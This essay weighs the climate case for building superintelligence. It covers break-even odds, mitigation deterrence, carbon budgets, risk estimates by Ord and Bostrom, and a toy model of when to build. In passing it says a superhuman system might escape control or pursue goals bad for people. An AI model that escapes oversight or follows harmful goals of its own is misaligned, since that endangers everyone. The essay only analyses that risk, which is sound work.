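Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, which develops data-centre sites with their own power. In a Fortune commentary, *Eric Schmidt* (2026), he argues that big technology companies should supply their own energy. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and his proposal might keep other people's electricity bills down, but it would help the climate only if the energy were clean. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If 27 gigawatts of gas plants ran continuously, they would emit around 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

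*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* responds to a stronger version of the bet, taken from Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024), in which people speed up AI development even though this worsens climate change. The chapter argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and finds no such evidence that a useful superintelligence is close. It also argues that solving climate change would require a great many self-interested people to change their behaviour, and there may be no way to achieve this that is effective, morally acceptable and quick. The chapter adds that a system able to solve such problems would need the freedom to set its own goals, some of which might be bad for people.

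It concludes that failure is much more likely than success, that any success would almost certainly come too late, and that the attempt could even cause human extinction. The last claim seems exaggerated as a point about emissions, since AI data centres produce about a seven-hundredth of the world's total. The attempt could also be worthwhile despite a high chance of failure. People sensibly buy fire extinguishers that they will probably never use, because an extinguisher costs little compared with the damage from a fire.

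### The odds needed to break even

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that building a superhuman system adds *C* = 3 billion tonnes of emissions. That is about ten years of emissions from all data centres at the rate the IEA's outlook implies for 2030, so it is generous to Schmidt's critics. Suppose also that a system that arrives in time, and whose advice people follow, saves *S* = 100 billion tonnes. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected saving is *pS*, and the bet breaks even when

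*p* = *C*/*S* = 3/100, or 3 percent.

Now suppose that hope of a rescue leads people to postpone cuts worth *D* = 20 billion tonnes. They lose those cuts whether or not the rescue comes, so the bet breaks even when

*p* = (*C* + *D*)/*S* = 23/100, or 23 percent.

Postponing emissions cuts therefore matters far more than the emissions from powering the AI. Twenty billion tonnes is about four months of the world's emissions. Each further billion tonnes, which the world emits in about six days, raises the chance of success needed to justify building the AI by one percentage point.

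The chance *p* is the product of several others. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the system arrives in time, a 50 percent chance that it then finds a cut nobody else would have found, and a 50 percent chance that people carry it out. Then *p* is 12.5 percent, which is enough for the first version of the bet but not for the second.

Building the system would be easier to justify if it could save more emissions. Saving 100 billion tonnes avoids only about 0.045°C of warming. If the system could save 1,000 billion tonnes, the break-even chances would fall to 0.3 percent and 2.3 percent. But the calculation assumes that none of the saving would happen without the extra emissions. If companies would have built the same system five years later using clean power, the only benefit of the extra emissions is having the system five years earlier.

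### Whether hope delays action

"Mitigation deterrence" is the tendency to cut emissions less because a technical fix seems available. Most experiments on it concern geoengineering or carbon removal, and their results are mixed. In 2016 Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz let Germans spend real money on offsetting emissions, after telling some of them that reflective particles could be used to cool the Earth. Those who were told about the particles bought more offsets than those who weren't. Perhaps the idea of dimming the sun convinced them that climate change was serious.

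Carbon removal sounds less alarming than dimming the sun, and may be more likely to reduce efforts to cut emissions. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly weakened their support for cutting emissions. An AI that promises to fix the climate, cure diseases and make everyone rich probably sounds more like carbon removal than like dimming the sun, but neither experiment tested that.

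In a 2022 game by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster, and one of them could use geoengineering. The others kept paying to reduce the danger even when that player used it. But the players with that option expected the others to stop paying, so they tended not to use geoengineering, even though everyone would have done better if they had.

Governments and companies decide when coal plants close, so evidence about them matters more than evidence about the public. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued in 2020 that promises of technologies such as nuclear power, carbon capture and carbon removal had repeatedly made it easier to put off emissions cuts, though we can't tell from history what governments would have done without those promises. Kondratenko and colleagues similarly argue that relying too optimistically on a few technological solutions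 often leads to expensive corrections later.

AI can also delay emissions cuts even when nobody is hoping it will solve climate change later. In 2025 Georgia Power, an American electricity company, won approval to run several coal units for longer than planned, largely because it expected demand from data centres. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts Altman's and Schmidt's hopes for the climate with the rising emissions of Google and Microsoft, both of which advertise their use of AI for sustainability. These examples don't show that the world has postponed 20 billion tonnes of cuts, but postponing about 7 billion would be enough to make a bet with a 10 percent chance of success no longer worthwhile.

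### Forecasts and the carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping global warming below a given level. In late 2025, Pierre Friedlingstein and colleagues at the Global Carbon Project estimated the budgets left at the start of 2026. The dates below assume that emissions stay at their 2025 level of about 42 billion tonnes a year.

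| Warming limit, with an even chance of staying below it | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Date it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | Early 2030 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | Mid-2038 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | Early 2051 |

Forecasts of superintelligence are much less precise. Altman's "few thousand days" could end in December 2032. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year isn't much use for planning a power station. Researchers might well give earlier dates now. Superintelligence could also come some time after machines match people. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, experts thought it would probably follow within 30 years.

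Even with a perfect machine, replacing old equipment would take time, and that equipment would emit about 525 billion tonnes before it wore out. If the machine arrived in December 2032 with every invention ready, the world would already have emitted about 295 billion tonnes since the start of 2026, bringing the total to 820 billion. That is over the 1.7°C budget but within the 2°C one. If it arrived in mid-2047, the total would be about 1,430 billion, well over both.

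The machine would therefore be too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, unless it arrived very soon and persuaded owners to scrap nearly everything. It could still help the world return to 1.5°C by making carbon removal cheap. The amount of removal needed would depend on what people did while waiting for the machine. The IEA's November projections range from about 2.9°C of warming in 2100 under existing policies to a temporary peak of about 1.7°C on its net-zero path. The difference is more than 25 times the 0.045°C of warming that the illustrative machine prevents.

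Governments that are too disorganised to build wind farms may also be too disorganised to carry out an AI's plan. So it may not help Schmidt to reply that governments won't follow the better path anyway.

### Technologies that could save or destroy

Losing the illustrative bet adds at most 23 billion tonnes of emissions. That figure leaves out the risk that a superhuman system escapes control and civilisation is lost, which can't be measured in tonnes.

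In a 2014 paper, Seth Baum described the "great downside dilemma", the decision whether to use a technology that could improve life enormously but could also end civilisation if it went wrong. One of his historical examples is the first nuclear weapon test. Physicists had to consider beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His current examples include artificial general intelligence and geoengineering with reflective particles. Baum thinks the right choice depends on how large the risk is and what life would be like without the technology. He adds that other technologies, including sustainable design and nuclear fusion, don't pose the dilemma.

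This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants superintelligence mainly to solve climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that AI would do so at about 1 in 10. On those figures, building a dangerous AI to prevent climate catastrophe would mean accepting a much larger risk to avoid a smaller one. Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and climate change could do terrible harm without ending civilisation. But people can reduce that harm with technologies that don't pose Baum's dilemma.

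The case for superintelligence is stronger if it would remove many threats at once, including pandemics and nuclear war. Ord put the total risk from all sources at about 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 10 percent, which leaves roughly 7 percent for the other threats. Removing all of them would not make up for a 10 percent risk from AI, but it might if developers could first reduce that risk to 2 percent, so the timing is important.

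### The best time to build it

Suppose, again for illustration, that a superintelligence built today would have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, and that safety research halves this chance every five years. Suppose also that other threats have a 0.2 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end them. Waiting one year reduces the risk from the superintelligence by about 1.3 percentage points and adds 0.2 points of risk from other threats, so it is worth waiting. Each further year of waiting reduces the risk from the superintelligence by less. The best time to build is after about 14 years, when another year would reduce that risk by only about 0.2 points. The combined risk by then is about 4.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for building at once.

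If people first halve the risk from other threats, to 0.1 percent a year, the best wait rises to about 19 years and the combined risk falls to 2.6 percent. Preparing for pandemics, keeping nuclear weapons under control and cutting emissions therefore give people more time to make AI safe, as well as being useful in themselves. Using an untested AI may be reasonable when the other threats are urgent, but less so when people have time to test it first.

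The best time to build a superhuman AI also depends on whose interests count. In a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it increases their expected years of life as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). In many of his more detailed models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

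Bostrom reached a very different answer in a 2003 essay that counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Sustainability is by definition about later generations, so anyone who wants superintelligence for the sake of sustainability should be closer to his 2003 view.

How much risk people are willing to take also depends on *η*, the number in the discounting formula that measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. If *η* is 1, they should accept quite a lot, but if it is 2 or more, they should accept very little unless AI also lengthens their lives.

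In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. According to Hindustan Times, he called building AI too fast "reckless" and said "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A former Anthropic researcher had recently warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei said he agreed with the researcher more than he disagreed.

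Even if the machine's inventions were certain to work, delaying them by two years would add about 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel, which would warm the climate by only about 0.03°C. In the illustrative model, the same delay would reduce the chance of the machine destroying civilisation from 10 percent to 7.6 percent.

A delay would be worth less if nobody used the time well. Safety research may also depend on having advanced systems to study, in which case stopping all development would slow the research too. A slowdown is also a collective-action problem, because each company or country would like the others to slow down while it continues. Amodei accepts that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying with an agreement. Shortages may cause some slowdown without one, since the IEA says a lack of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power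 equipment is already limiting how fast companies can build data centres.

### Using narrow AI in the meantime

People could keep using existing AI tools even if the development of superintelligence slowed. The IEA estimates that these tools could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Achieving a quarter of that would offset the 350 million tonnes it expects all data centres to emit that year, whether or not they run AI.

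Narrow AI could also ease the grid shortage. The IEA estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, partly by measuring how much current the lines can safely carry in cool or windy weather. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* puts the total capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts. The extra capacity wouldn't always be where data centres or wind farms needed it, but it would be available sooner than new lines, which can take a decade to build.

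Narrow tools have risks too. A program that helps biologists design a vaccine might also help someone design a more dangerous virus, even if it is bad at everything else. Software that adjusts a building's heating poses no comparable danger, so governments could encourage some tools while restricting others.

So far, energy companies have been slow to adopt even the safe AI tools. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that technology companies are spending billions on data centres while the energy sector struggles to adopt AI that could reduce emissions. Public data is also scarce, because open-data policies cover only about 10 percent of the world's electricity use. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle, which they could address by training their staff.
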